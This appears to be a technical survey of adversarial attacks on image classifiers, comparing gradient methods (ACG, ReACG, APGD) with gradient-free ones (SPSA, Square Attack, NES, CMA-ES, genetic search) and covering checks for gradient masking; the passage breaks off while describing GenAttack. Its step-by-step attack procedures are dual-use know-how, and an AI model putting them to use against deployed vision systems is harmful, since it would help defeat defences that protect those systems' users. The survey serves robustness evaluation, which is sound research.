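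ACG and APGD use the same step-size rule and one gradient per step, so comparing them on the same loss mostly shows the effect of the choice of direction. But APGD also averages each move with the previous one, using weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and ACG does not. Suppose that ε is 0.1, the step size η is 0.2, and a pixel has just risen by 0.04 to its limit of 0.10 when its direction reverses. ACG moves it to −0.10, while APGD moves it to 0.10 − 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.04 = −0.04. Some of ACG's longer moves may therefore come from the lack of averaging rather than from the conjugate direction.

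### The test on 64 robust models

In 2022, Yamamura and co-authors compared ACG with APGD on 64 robust models. Each attack maximized the margin loss for 100 steps, from either one or five starting points. ACG had the higher success rate on 63 of the models, mostly by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. APGD's step rule had improved on well-tuned PGD by about the same amount.

Averaged over the CIFAR-10 models, only ACG succeeded on 0.68% of images and only APGD on 0.06%, which would be 68 and 6 images in a test set of 10,000. Chance is unlikely to explain so uneven a split, so ACG's advantage looks real, though small.

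The gain was much larger, at 6.1 points, on a CIFAR-10 network by Ding and co-authors. APGD succeeded on 49.67% of images and ACG on 55.77%.

### Better directions or more classes?

The gradient of the margin loss pushes towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest. Suppose an image shows a cat, and the model ranks "dog" second and "deer" third. The largest margin that any allowed perturbation can reach is −0.2 for "dog" and +0.4 for "deer". An attack that keeps climbing towards "dog" fails, even though an adversarial example exists for "deer". It succeeds only if its path enters a region where "deer" scores higher than "dog".

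ACG changed the class it was heading for on 42.47% of inputs, compared with 1.36% for APGD. On the images where only ACG fooled the model, the two attacks ended on different classes 96.14% of the time. Climbing the same peak of the loss more effectively would usually lead to the same class, so it can explain at most about 4% of the successes that only ACG achieved.

Yamamura and co-authors also defined a diversity index to measure how varied an attack's search is, and ACG scored higher on it than APGD. Diversity alone can't be enough, because randomly drawn points would also be diverse but would rarely fool a robust model. An attack also has to increase the loss once it has found a promising region.

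#### Targeted APGD

If the benefit comes from trying more classes, then an attack that is forced to try them should do at least as well with ordinary gradients. Croce and Hein had already tested such attacks on the network by Ding and co-authors, which allows a rough comparison:

| Attack | Loss | Runs of 100 steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted APGD | Margin | 5 | 50.33% |
| Untargeted APGD | DLR | 5 | 50.26% |
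| ACG | Margin | 5 | 44.23% |
| Targeted APGD | Targeted DLR | 9 | 41.74% |

ACG closed about 70% of the gap between untargeted and targeted APGD, using five runs to targeted APGD's nine. The extra runs could account for the rest of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of targeted APGD's advantage, since untargeted APGD had left accuracy above 50% even with five random starts. FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, showed the same pattern on this network, leaving 47.18% accuracy in its untargeted version and 42.47% in its targeted version. The untargeted versions of two quite different optimizers had therefore been missing the same kind of error.

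The network by Ding and co-authors is an extreme case, but on most of the other CIFAR-10 networks in Croce and Hein's comparison, targeting improved APGD by 1 to 3.5 points, compared with ACG's usual gain of 0.2 to 1.2 points.

These results come from separate experiments, so they don't settle the question. Running both attacks against one fixed class would test this more directly. Neither attack could then benefit from switching classes, so any advantage ACG kept would have to come from its search directions or its longer moves.

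### Rescaling-ACG

Yamamura and colleagues proposed in 2024 that ACG succeeds because its successive points are far apart, and that moving them further apart would expose more classes. Their attack, Rescaling-ACG (ReACG), makes two changes to ACG.

Conjugate-gradient attacks add β times the old direction to the new gradient. Averaged over 10,000 images, the size of β was below 10 at some iterations and about 500 at others, presumably because the denominator in its formula was close to zero. A very large β makes the attack repeat its previous step. Suppose the old direction is (1, 1) and the new gradient is (3, −4). With β = 2, the new direction is (5, −2), so the second pixel's step reverses. With β = 500, it is (503, 496). The attack uses only the signs, so it takes the same step as before, which does nothing to pixels already at their limit. ReACG checks whether β is larger than the average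 ratio between the gradient's entries and those of the old direction. If so, it recomputes β from gradients rescaled to length 1 and keeps the result if it is smaller.

The second change keeps the step size large for longer. Yamamura and colleagues used Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, to choose new checkpoints on five CIFAR-10 networks. In a 100-iteration run, the attack can now first halve the step at iteration 43 instead of 22.

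They tested the attack on the top ten models for each of three datasets on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, as it stood in October 2023. All attacks ran for 100 iterations from the original image. ReACG left the lowest accuracy on 25 of the 30 models with the margin loss and on 28 with the DLR loss. Averaging the published accuracies gives the following reductions relative to APGD, in percentage points:

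| Dataset | Classes | ACG, margin loss | ReACG, margin loss | ACG, DLR loss | ReACG, DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.33 |

The gains are largest on ImageNet, as the class-switching explanation predicts. But the ImageNet tests also used different architectures and a smaller perturbation limit, 4/255 instead of 8/255, so the number of classes may not be the only reason.

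Three CIFAR models by Bai and co-authors, each combining two networks, lower ReACG's average gains. With the margin loss, APGD beat both versions of ACG on all three models. On one of them, accuracy was 40.70% under APGD and 41.64% under ACG. Without these models, ReACG's average gain with the margin loss would be 0.36 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on CIFAR-100. Even on these models, ReACG caused errors on some images where APGD had failed, so running both attacks would find more errors than running either alone.

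Measurements of the search fit the hypothesis. Rescaling β increased the distance between successive points, and ReACG stayed with a single wrong class on fewer images than ACG. But the practical effects were small, and neither change alone lowered accuracy by more than 0.13 points on nine models with the margin loss. The comparison between ReACG and APGD is also less controlled than the one between ACG and APGD, because APGD kept its original checkpoints throughout and might have benefited from the new schedule too.

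The benefit also depends on the number of iterations. On typical CIFAR models, ReACG was ahead of ACG with up to about 200 iterations, but ACG was ahead with 400 or more. On ImageNet, ReACG was ahead at every iteration count up to 1,000. With several random starts, it stayed ahead on all three datasets.

*Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) offers separate evidence on long moves. It replaces the first two of APGD's 100 steps with steps based on the raw gradient, which lowered accuracy more than sign steps did at that stage. The paper attributes the strength of sign steps later in a run to the larger changes they make.

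### Other ways to vary the search

An attack can reach different classes without conjugate gradients by starting from different places. Ordinary random starts vary the pixels but may barely change the ranking of the classes. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) instead picks a random direction in logit space, moves the image so that its logits shift that way, and starts the main attack from there. According to the paper, this gives more varied starting points than first running a targeted attack towards each wrong class.

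Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), from 2022, also uses the model's outputs to choose its starting points. *SoK* (2024) compares A³'s published results with ACG's on ten robust CIFAR-10 networks. A³'s success rate was 0.3 to 1.0 points higher on nine of them and 0.2 points lower on the other. The attacks did not have matched budgets, so the comparison doesn't show which one searches better per gradient, but it suggests that well-chosen starting points can make up for a simpler step rule.

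In *Appropriate Balance of Diversification and Intensification Improves Performance and Efficiency* (2024), Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, the group behind ACG, found that repeated random starts have a limited ability to reach different local maxima. Their new attack combines several direction rules, several losses and several target classes. It beat recently proposed attacks on about 88% of 41 robust convolutional networks and on all ten more advanced models, some of them transformers.

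Varying the loss can also work with APGD's own steps. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) optimizes a small set of perturbations against eight losses at once. For each loss, the attack takes the highest value that any perturbation in the set has reached, and it tries to raise the lowest of these eight values. One perturbation can therefore raise the margin loss while another raises the cross-entropy. The attack smooths this objective to get a usable gradient, which it follows with APGD's momentum rule. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it outperformed attacks with more advanced optimizers, as well as a set of eight separate attacks, one for each loss. If that holds at equal compute, varying the objective helps more than choosing a more elaborate search direction.

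### Momentum, Nesterov and Adam

ACG's direction resembles momentum, which also adds a multiple of the previous direction to the current gradient. Momentum uses a fixed multiple, while ACG's multiple, β, changes at every step and can be negative. Momentum attacks such as MI-FGSM average out gradient components that keep changing sign. Lin and co-authors adapted Nesterov momentum for attacks as NI-FGSM, which computes the gradient at the point where the accumulated momentum would carry the image.

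Adam, an optimizer widely used to train neural networks, keeps two running averages for each pixel. One, m, averages the gradient, and the other, v, averages its square:

step direction = m / √v

Adam divides the momentum m by √v, which enlarges the moves of pixels whose slopes have been small. Under an L-infinity limit, though, the usual step uses only the sign of each component, and m/√v has the same signs as m because √v is positive. Adam with a sign step therefore takes the same steps as momentum with a sign step. For example, if m is (0.6, −0.01) and √v is (0.6, 0.02), Adam's direction is (1, −0.5), but its signs are (+, −), the same as those of m.

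Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, point out this equivalence and avoid it by dropping the sign. Their attack scales Adam's direction to a set L2 length, shrinks that length over the run and clips the result to the L-infinity ball. They ran it for ten steps on 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16/255, attacking four ordinarily trained networks. They also measured transfer, meaning how often the altered images fooled other networks that had played no part in the attack. For images made on Inception-v3, the success rates were:

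| Attack | Inception-v3 (attacked) | Inception-v4 (transfer) | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with a random start | 99.8% | 18.9% | 6.1% |
| PGD from the original image | 100% | 27.5% | 6.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 54.3% | 13.9% |
| Adam | 100% | 60.7% | 17.0% |

Adam and MI-FGSM had identical success rates on the attacked network in all four cases, either 100% or 99.5%. The experiment gives no evidence that Adam finds errors that momentum misses, but these networks were so easy to fool that there was almost no room for a difference.

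Adam had an advantage only in transfer, where it beat MI-FGSM on all 24 pairs of attacked and unseen networks, by 1.1 to 6.4 points. Transfer matters to an attacker who cannot query the real target, but it is a different goal from finding the worst perturbation for a known model. PGD was nearly perfect on Inception-v3 but transferred poorly, which Yin and colleagues compare to overfitting in training. They chose Adam's two decay rates by grid search but left MI-FGSM's momentum setting at 1.0, so better tuning may account for some of Adam's gain in transfer.

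## When do attacks without gradients succeed where gradient attacks fail?

A gradient describes how the loss changes very close to an image. An attack without gradients compares the loss at points farther apart, so it can make progress where the local slope is zero or points the wrong way. But each query gives much less information than a gradient, so on a network with useful gradients, such an attack usually finds fewer adversarial examples than PGD and takes far more computation.

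### Losses with useless slopes

Suppose that a defence rounds pixel values before it classifies an image. The loss then rises in jumps, for instance by 0.1 each time the change to one pixel, δ, passes a multiple of 0.02:

L(δ) = 0.1 × ⌊δ / 0.02⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. Over any long distance this staircase climbs with a slope of 5, but each stair is flat. The derivative is zero almost everywhere, and PGD stays where it is. A finite difference instead measures the loss on both sides of the current point:

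slope ≈ (L(δ + h) − L(δ − h)) / 2h

The result depends on the distance h. At δ = 0.01, in the middle of a stair:

| h | L(δ + h) | L(δ − h) | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.012 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 8.3 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 5 |

The smallest h stays on one stair and finds nothing. The largest spans several stairs and recovers the overall slope.

A loss's gradient can also be misleading. For example, L(δ) = 5δ − 0.02 sin(500δ) is a ramp with small, fast ripples. At δ = 0, the ramp contributes 5 to the derivative and the ripples contribute −10, so the derivative is −5 and PGD steps down the ramp. A finite difference with h = 0.04 gives 4.5, because the ripples are small compared with the ramp's rise over that distance.

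Some kinds of gradient masking also defeat finite differences. In the earlier example of a classifier with oversized logits, rounding made the cross-entropy exactly zero at the image and every nearby point, so its finite differences are zero too. A gradient-free attack on that model also needs the margin loss.

Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, explain that the estimates from this kind of sampling, averaged over Gaussian random directions, follow the gradient of a blurred copy of the loss. Blurring turns the staircase into a nearly straight ramp and flattens the ripples. On a smooth loss, the average estimate approaches the ordinary gradient as the sampling distance shrinks, so this kind of attack has little advantage over PGD there. The randomized attack by Li and colleagues, described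 earlier, also blurs the loss, but by averaging gradients from nearby points. That works on ripples but fails on a staircase, where all of those gradients are zero.

### SPSA

Measuring one pixel value at a time would take 6,144 queries for a single gradient of a CIFAR-10 image. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall introduced in 1992, changes all the values at once. Uesato and colleagues turned it into an attack:

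1. Draw n random vectors v, in which every entry is +1 or −1.
2. For each v, query the model at the current image plus hv and minus hv, and compute the finite difference of the loss.
3. Multiply that number by v to get a rough estimate of the whole gradient.
4. Average the n estimates.
5. Step along the average to raise the loss, then project.

For example, if the true gradient is (3, −0.5), then v = (1, 1) gives a finite difference of 2.5 and the estimate (2.5, 2.5), while v = (1, −1) gives a finite difference of 3.5 and the estimate (3.5, −3.5). The average of the two estimates is the true gradient, (3, −0.5).

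A single estimate is poor because each entry also includes noise from the slopes of all the other pixel values. If an image has d pixel values with slopes of similar size, the noise in one entry is about √d times the slope, and averaging n estimates divides it by √n. For a CIFAR-10 image and n = 8,192, the noise is about 0.6 times the slope, and the estimate has the right sign about 95% of the time. With n = 16, the sign is right only about 53% of the time.

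Uesato and colleagues used n = 8,192 estimates per step for up to 100 steps, or as many as 1.6 million queries per image, though many runs finished in fewer than ten steps. They also tested different values of n on an undefended ImageNet classifier with 75% accuracy. SPSA reduced its accuracy to 29% with n = 256, 2% with n = 2,048 and 0% with n = 8,192. NES, which draws Gaussian directions, gave nearly the same results. ZOO, which estimates slopes along single coordinates, reduced accuracy only to 10% at the largest n.

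### Square Attack

Square Attack doesn't estimate slopes at all. It makes a random change, keeps it if the margin improves and discards it otherwise. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, give this procedure for an L-infinity limit:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, setting each colour channel of each stripe to +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose the side of a square from a schedule that shrinks over the run.
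3. Place the square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the perturbation in the whole square to +ε or to −ε.
4. Query the model once. Keep the change if the margin is the highest so far.
5. Repeat until the model misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

The only setting is p, the share of the image that the first square covers. With p = 0.05, a 32 × 32 image starts with squares of 7 × 7 pixels. In a run of 10,000 queries, the attack first halves p at iteration 10, which gives squares of 5 × 5, and it changes single pixels from iteration 2,000. The shrinking squares play the same role as APGD's shrinking steps. The attack also keeps every perturbation at a corner of the L-infinity ball, except at pixels that would leave the valid range, so each change is large enough to cross many stairs of a staircase loss.

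The shape of the change matters because convolutional networks apply small square filters to an image, and a square patch fully covers more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared versions of the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, and all of them succeeded every time. Changing randomly scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average, compared with 73 for squares with one sign per colour channel and 93 for rectangles. The starting stripes alone fooled one network on at least half of the images.

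The convergence theory gives no reason to expect the attack to find better maxima than PGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant of the attack reaches points where the gradient is small, assuming a smooth loss and no limit on the perturbation. As with Frank-Wolfe, such a point may be a poor local maximum.

### Which attack broke which defence

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues attacked five published defences, and their results are often cited as a success for gradient-free search. SPSA was responsible for only two of the four defeats:

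| Defence | Test | Original accuracy | Final accuracy | Attack responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 75% | 10% or less | SPSA |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, ε = 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ε = 2/255 | 36% | 1% or less | Gradient steps on the average loss |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, ε = 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD |
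| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 47% | 47% | None |

PixelDefend cleans each image before classifying it, using a generative model to move the image towards more probable pixel values. This cleaning is a long optimization, and gradients vanish when they are propagated back through it. SPSA avoids this problem because it needs only the final output. The attack was still slow because every query ran the whole cleaning process, so Uesato and colleagues tested only 100 images. JPEG compression rounds the numbers it uses to describe an image, so its output changes in steps, somewhat like a staircase.

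The other two defences had usable gradients, but the original evaluations did not use them. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network, so PGD can differentiate through it and the classifier together. Its designers had built adversarial images for the undefended classifier and checked whether they still worked after denoising. The third defence resizes and pads each image at random. The attack drew a new resizing at every step and followed the resulting gradients, which raises the loss averaged over the random choices.

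PGD also beat a detector built on the same kind of generative model. The detector flagged 99.7% of ordinary adversarial images as improbable, along with 1% of clean ones. When Uesato and colleagues added the image's probability to the objective and ran PGD again, the detector flagged none of the new images.

SPSA was a weaker attack than PGD on the adversarially trained network from Madry and co-authors. The network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA, compared with 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only two of the 1,000 sampled images (0.2%).

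### A test for gradient masking

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) tells evaluators to compare gradient-free attacks with gradient attacks. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and also has the gradients, so gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse. If one does better, that is strong evidence of gradient masking, and the evaluator should find out why the gradient attack is failing and fix the attack.

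They apply the rule to single images as well as to averages, because comparing average accuracies can hide errors that only one attack found. They also recommend trying an attack that sees only the predicted label, because a defence that rounds or thresholds its scores can stop SPSA and Square Attack. Label-only attacks need many more queries.

#### When the gradient-free attack wins

When a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack, the gradient attack is missing errors, but the gradients may still be useful. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST network defended by logit squeezing, which trains a network to keep its logits small. They report 70.6% accuracy after one run of PGD and 2.6% after one run of Square Attack. That gap suggests gradient masking, but PGD with 10,000 random restarts reduced accuracy to 5.0%. Most runs ended at poor local maxima, while a few starting points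 let PGD follow the gradients to adversarial examples. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same defence, PGD with 100 restarts beat Square Attack, reducing accuracy to 1.7% compared with 7.2%.

Restarts helped less on the MNIST network that Madry and co-authors trained against L-infinity attacks, once the attacker had an L2 limit instead. These are robust accuracies at an L2 limit of 2.5:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
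|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 36.0% |
| SignHunter | 94.9% |
| SimBA | 75.8% |
| Bandit attack | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | 2.4% |

The last four attacks use no gradients and had 10,000 queries per image. Square Attack's results leave no doubt that the network masks its gradients. The experiment also helps explain the result from Li and colleagues, whose randomized attack reduced a similarly trained network's accuracy from 92.8% to 0% at an L2 limit of 4. Masking probably contributed to that drop, but their PGD also seems to have been badly tuned, since a single run of PGD in the newer experiment left only 57.6% accuracy at the smaller limit of 3.

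#### When the gradient-free attack loses

The table also shows how a model with masked gradients can pass the test. An evaluator who compared PGD only with SignHunter would have seen the gradient-free attack do much worse, as the rule predicts, and concluded that the gradients were sound. But SignHunter did worse because it moves every pixel by the same amount, so with an L2 limit of 2.5 and 784 pixels it can change each one by only 0.09. A strong L2 attack concentrates larger changes on fewer pixels. The model would also have passed a comparison with SimBA, and a comparison with the bandit attack would barely have raised suspicion.

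Gradient-free attacks fail for a different reason on randomized models, which Carlini and colleagues name as the most common kind of model that defeats them. Square Attack compares each new margin with the best one it has recorded. If the true margin is −1.0 but a lucky random draw returns −0.7, the attack stores −0.7 and then rejects a change that improves the true margin to −0.8. Finite-difference estimates become inaccurate because they divide the noise by 2h. If each loss value in the staircase example carried random noise of about 0.1, the estimated slope would be off by about 1.8 with h = 0.04 and by about 18 with h = 0.004.

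Averaging several queries at each point reduces the noise, but it multiplies the number of queries, which can already exceed 100,000 per image. For a differentiable model with random preprocessing, gradient steps on the average loss are usually the better choice, as they were against random resizing. Resistance to both PGD and Square Attack is therefore weak evidence that a randomized model is robust.

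### The MNIST challenge

Madry and co-authors released their MNIST network as a public challenge, and researchers competed to lower its accuracy at ε = 0.3 with no limit on computation. Most used gradients. By the time Andriushchenko and colleagues tried Square Attack, the best white-box attack had lowered accuracy to 88.13%. Square Attack lowered it to 88.25%, a difference of 12 images out of 10,000. It used 50 runs of 20,000 queries, or up to a million queries per image. SignHunter had lowered accuracy only to 91.47%.

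On a second MNIST network, trained with TRADES, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 92.58%, while the best white-box attack had reduced it to 93.33%. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, Square Attack also beat the gradient-based parts of AutoAttack on all nine MNIST models in Croce and Hein's evaluation.

Neither network has a component meant to hide its gradients, but adversarial training rewards anything that makes the training attack fail, so a network can learn to mask its gradients as well as to resist perturbations. Uesato and colleagues checked the CIFAR-10 network for masking and found almost no sign of it. The L2 results show that the MNIST network masks its gradients for at least one kind of perturbation limit. The size of the ball may also matter, because an L-infinity limit of 0.3 is nearly ten times 8/255, and the slope at one point is a poorer guide to the rest of a larger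 ball.

The result on the first network is only weak evidence against PGD. Strong gradient attacks reached the same accuracy as Square Attack, so the errors it found were not, as a group, beyond their reach. The result on the TRADES network does undermine the claim that agreement among PGD runs makes PGD a universal adversary, because random squares found errors on at least 75 images that the best white-box attack had missed.

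### The check on kernel machines

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that several kernel machines, which classify an image by its similarity to each training image, resisted attacks better than small neural networks. To rule out gradient masking, they compared PGD with SPSA, which doesn't need the model's gradients. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type of model except the Laplace random-feature classifier.

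This classifier approximates a kernel with a sum of random waves. The table gives its accuracy on KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, where it scored 89.43% before any attack:

| ε | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 87.22% | 77.11% |
| 4/255 | 85.84% | 56.25% |
| 8/255 | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| 20/255 | 81.08% | 8.55% |

Judged by PGD alone, this model would have ranked among the most robust in the comparison. Yadav and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to the distribution from which the model draws the frequencies of its waves. For a Laplace kernel this is the Cauchy distribution, which produces some extremely high frequencies. A high-frequency wave is steeper than a low-frequency one but no taller, so it dominates the gradient while hardly affecting the loss over a longer distance, like the ripples in the earlier example. Gaussian random-feature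 classifiers have far fewer high-frequency waves, and PGD recovered from them over several steps. On Fashion-MNIST at 8/255, PGD left a Gaussian classifier with 42.91% accuracy, compared with 49.19% for SPSA.

The failed check is convincing, but the passes are much weaker evidence. Yadav and colleagues averaged only 16 estimates per SPSA step, or 32 for one family of models. For a 784-pixel image, averaging 16 estimates gives the right sign for a typical slope only about 56% of the time, so the attack was weak. On a Gaussian support vector machine, PGD left 8.29% of Fashion-MNIST images correctly classified at 20/255, while SPSA left 50.23%. This weakness hardly matters for a model that PGD has already broken, but it matters more for their most robust model, an adversarially trained Gaussian classifier that kept 82.40% accuracy on KMNIST under PGD at 20/255 and 85.24% under SPSA. Running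 SPSA with thousands of estimates per step, or using Square Attack, would test that model's robustness much better.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by letting the network guess a label and rewarding correct guesses. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way looked far more robust to PGD than the same network with ordinary supervised training:

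| Training | PGD | APGD with cross-entropy | AutoAttack, including Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.00% | 15.42% | 11.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.77% | 16.71% | 11.96% |

The supervised network did better under APGD than under PGD, although APGD is normally the stronger attack. AutoAttack therefore probably ran with a smaller limit, so the figures are best compared within each column. Reinforcement learning's lead falls from 51 points under PGD to 1.3 under APGD and 0.4 under the full AutoAttack ensemble.

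A gradient attack was therefore enough to remove nearly all of the apparent robustness. To find out why PGD struggled, Zou and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients. It was about 0.8 on the supervised network but about −0.2 on the other, so each step there tended to undo part of the one before. They credit AutoAttack's success to an adaptive loss, but this version of APGD uses the cross-entropy throughout. APGD's shrinking steps seem a likelier explanation, because PGD kept its step size fixed for all 250 iterations.

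Adversarial images that Zou and colleagues made by running PGD on the supervised network also fooled the reinforcement-learning network, reducing its accuracy to 8.29%. Carlini and colleagues recommend such transfer attacks as a separate check for gradient masking, and this one needed no gradient-free optimizer.

### What Square Attack adds to AutoAttack

Zou and colleagues give accuracies for each part of AutoAttack. On each of the four networks they tested, the figures for targeted APGD and FAB are identical, which suggests that each figure counts the images that survived that attack and all earlier ones. If so, Square Attack broke a further 1.8 to 3.0% of the test images after the three gradient attacks. It broke the most additional images on a network that combined reinforcement learning with one-step adversarial training, which can produce masked gradients.

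These networks are small and much less robust than the leading models. The comparison by Scionis and colleagues offers indirect evidence about stronger networks. Under L-infinity limits, AutoAttack beat their purely gradient-based ensemble by only 0.2 points. Square Attack could have contributed more than that, since each ensemble may have found errors that the other missed. Still, the small gap suggests that on well-trained networks, gradient-free search is worth running mainly as a check on the gradients.

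## What do evolutionary and other population searches add?

A population search keeps many candidate perturbations, or a probability distribution that generates them, and uses their losses to decide where to look next. Most experiments measure how many queries these attacks need to fool networks that PGD also fools easily. There is much less evidence that population searches find errors a white-box attack misses. They are most useful when the attacker has no gradient to follow, such as when choosing which single pixel to change.

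### Natural evolution strategies

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, built an attack on natural evolution strategies (NES). Instead of the loss L at the current image x, NES maximizes the average loss over a cloud of random points around x:

J(x) = average of L(x + σu)

Here u is a vector of independent Gaussian noise and σ sets the width of the cloud. The gradient of J needs only values of L:

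1. Let π(θ) be the density of the cloud at a point θ. J(x) is the integral of L(θ)π(θ), and moving x changes only π, so ∇J is the integral of L(θ)∇π(θ).
2. Since ∇π = π∇log π, this integral is again an average over the cloud, of L(θ)∇log π(θ).
3. For a Gaussian cloud, ∇log π(θ) = (θ − x)/σ², which equals u/σ.

The gradient is therefore the average of L(x + σu)u/σ. The attack draws its noise in opposite pairs, and each pair contributes

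(L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)) u / 2σ

This is SPSA's finite difference with Gaussian noise instead of ±1 entries. J is the blurred copy of the loss described earlier, so NES follows the gradient of J rather than that of L. Ilyas and colleagues then take a sign step and project, as PGD does. Despite its name, NES does not select among candidates or carry any of them into the next round.

How much NES differs from PGD depends on σ. The earlier example of a ramp with ripples, L(δ) = 5δ − 0.02 sin(500δ), has a slope of −5 at δ = 0, even though the ramp rises overall. Blurring with σ = 0.01 removes the ripples and gives a slope of 5. With σ = 0.001, the slope is −3.8, which still has the wrong sign. Roith and colleagues used σ = 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, so their version of NES would fail on mostly the same losses as PGD.

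On targeted attacks against Inception V3 at ε = 0.05, NES succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images, with a median of 11,550 queries. In a similar test by Chen and colleagues, PGD succeeded on all 250 images with about nine gradients each. NES is therefore useful to an attacker who has no gradients, but this result is no reason for an evaluator who has gradients to switch from PGD. Ilyas and colleagues also attacked a model that returned only its top label. They replaced the loss with the target class's rank, averaged over randomly shifted copies of the image, and this attack took a median of 2.7 million queries.

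*NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) searches for a distribution whose samples are likely to be adversarial. The attack beat the best black-box or white-box attacks in most tests on two undefended and 13 defended networks. It may have found errors that gradient attacks missed, but those gradient attacks predate AutoAttack, and many defences of the time masked their gradients.

### CMA-ES

The simplest evolution strategy, (1+1)-ES, keeps one perturbation, adds random noise to it, and replaces it with the result if the loss is at least as high. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) uses a version that doubles the noise scale after a success and divides it by 2^¼ after a failure, so the scale is stable when one attempt in five succeeds.

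The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) also learns which pixels should change together. Each generation goes as follows:

1. Draw perturbations from a Gaussian with mean m and covariance σ²C.
2. Rank them by loss and keep the best, for instance the top half.
3. Move m to a weighted average of those.
4. Stretch C along directions that have worked.
5. Increase σ if recent moves of the mean point the same way, and reduce it if they cancel out.

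The update in step 4 is

new C = (1 − a − b)C + a · ppᵀ + b · Σᵢ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ

where p is a running average of the mean's past moves, yᵢ is the step from the old mean to the i-th best sample, divided by σ, and a, b and wᵢ are weights. Suppose that C starts as the identity matrix, the two best steps are (2, 1) and (1, 2), a is 0 and b is 0.2. The new C has 1.3 on its diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. Its variance is 1.7 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.9 along (1, −1), so the next generation mostly raises or lowers both pixels together.

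For a CIFAR-10 image, the CMA-ES covariance matrix C has 9.4 million entries, as many as the Hessian. Diagonal CMA-ES keeps only one scale per pixel value, which makes it much faster but discards the correlations between pixel values.

#### Three strategies compared

Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, compared three strategies on an undefended ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each attack could make 10,000 queries per image, and these are the success rates:

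| Attack | Untargeted, ε = 0.01 | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1)-ES | 22.1% | 70.7% | 6.2% |
| NES | 35.7% | 89.8% | 4.2% |
| CMA-ES | 83.5% | 99.9% | 77.1% |

CMA-ES won by a wide margin, but much of the gap in the last column probably comes from the settings, because NES ran with a population of one. A gradient estimate from a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions gets the sign of a typical partial derivative right only slightly more than half the time. In the tests by Roith and colleagues, NES used 50 samples per step with a limit of 100,000 queries and failed on only 0.8% of targeted ResNet-50 attacks.

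The comparison also provides no evidence about errors that PGD misses, because Qiu and colleagues attacked only undefended networks and did not run PGD. In *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2019) also ranked CMA-ES first among four evolutionary algorithms. They let every attack run until it succeeded, so they could compare the attacks only by the quality of the altered images.

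#### A robust network

Meunier and colleagues did include PGD when they attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained adversarially. They used 1,000 images, a limit of 8/256, and up to 20,000 queries for each black-box attack:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 36% |
| (1+1)-ES with Cauchy noise | 31.7% |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 34.7% |
| CMA-ES | 40.2% |
| Parsimonious attack | 42% |

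Both CMA-ES and the parsimonious attack, a combinatorial search over the corners of the L-infinity ball, found errors that this run of PGD had missed. But PGD used only 20 gradients and a single step size of 1/256, while CMA-ES averaged about 2,300 queries. Meunier and colleagues report no PGD run with restarts, more steps or a margin loss. Under the test for gradient masking described earlier, the next step would be to improve the gradient attack.

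### Genetic attacks

A genetic algorithm builds new candidates by combining old ones. In Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, a targeted attack under an L-infinity limit runs as follows:

1. Fill the population with random perturbations from the ball.
2. Score each one by its fitness, log p − log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the target class.
3. Copy the fittest into the next generation unchanged.
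4. To fill each remaining place, draw two parents, favouring fitter ones.
5. Build a child by taking each pixel value at random from one parent or the other (crossover).
6. Add random noise to some of the child's pixel values (mutation), then clip to the limit.

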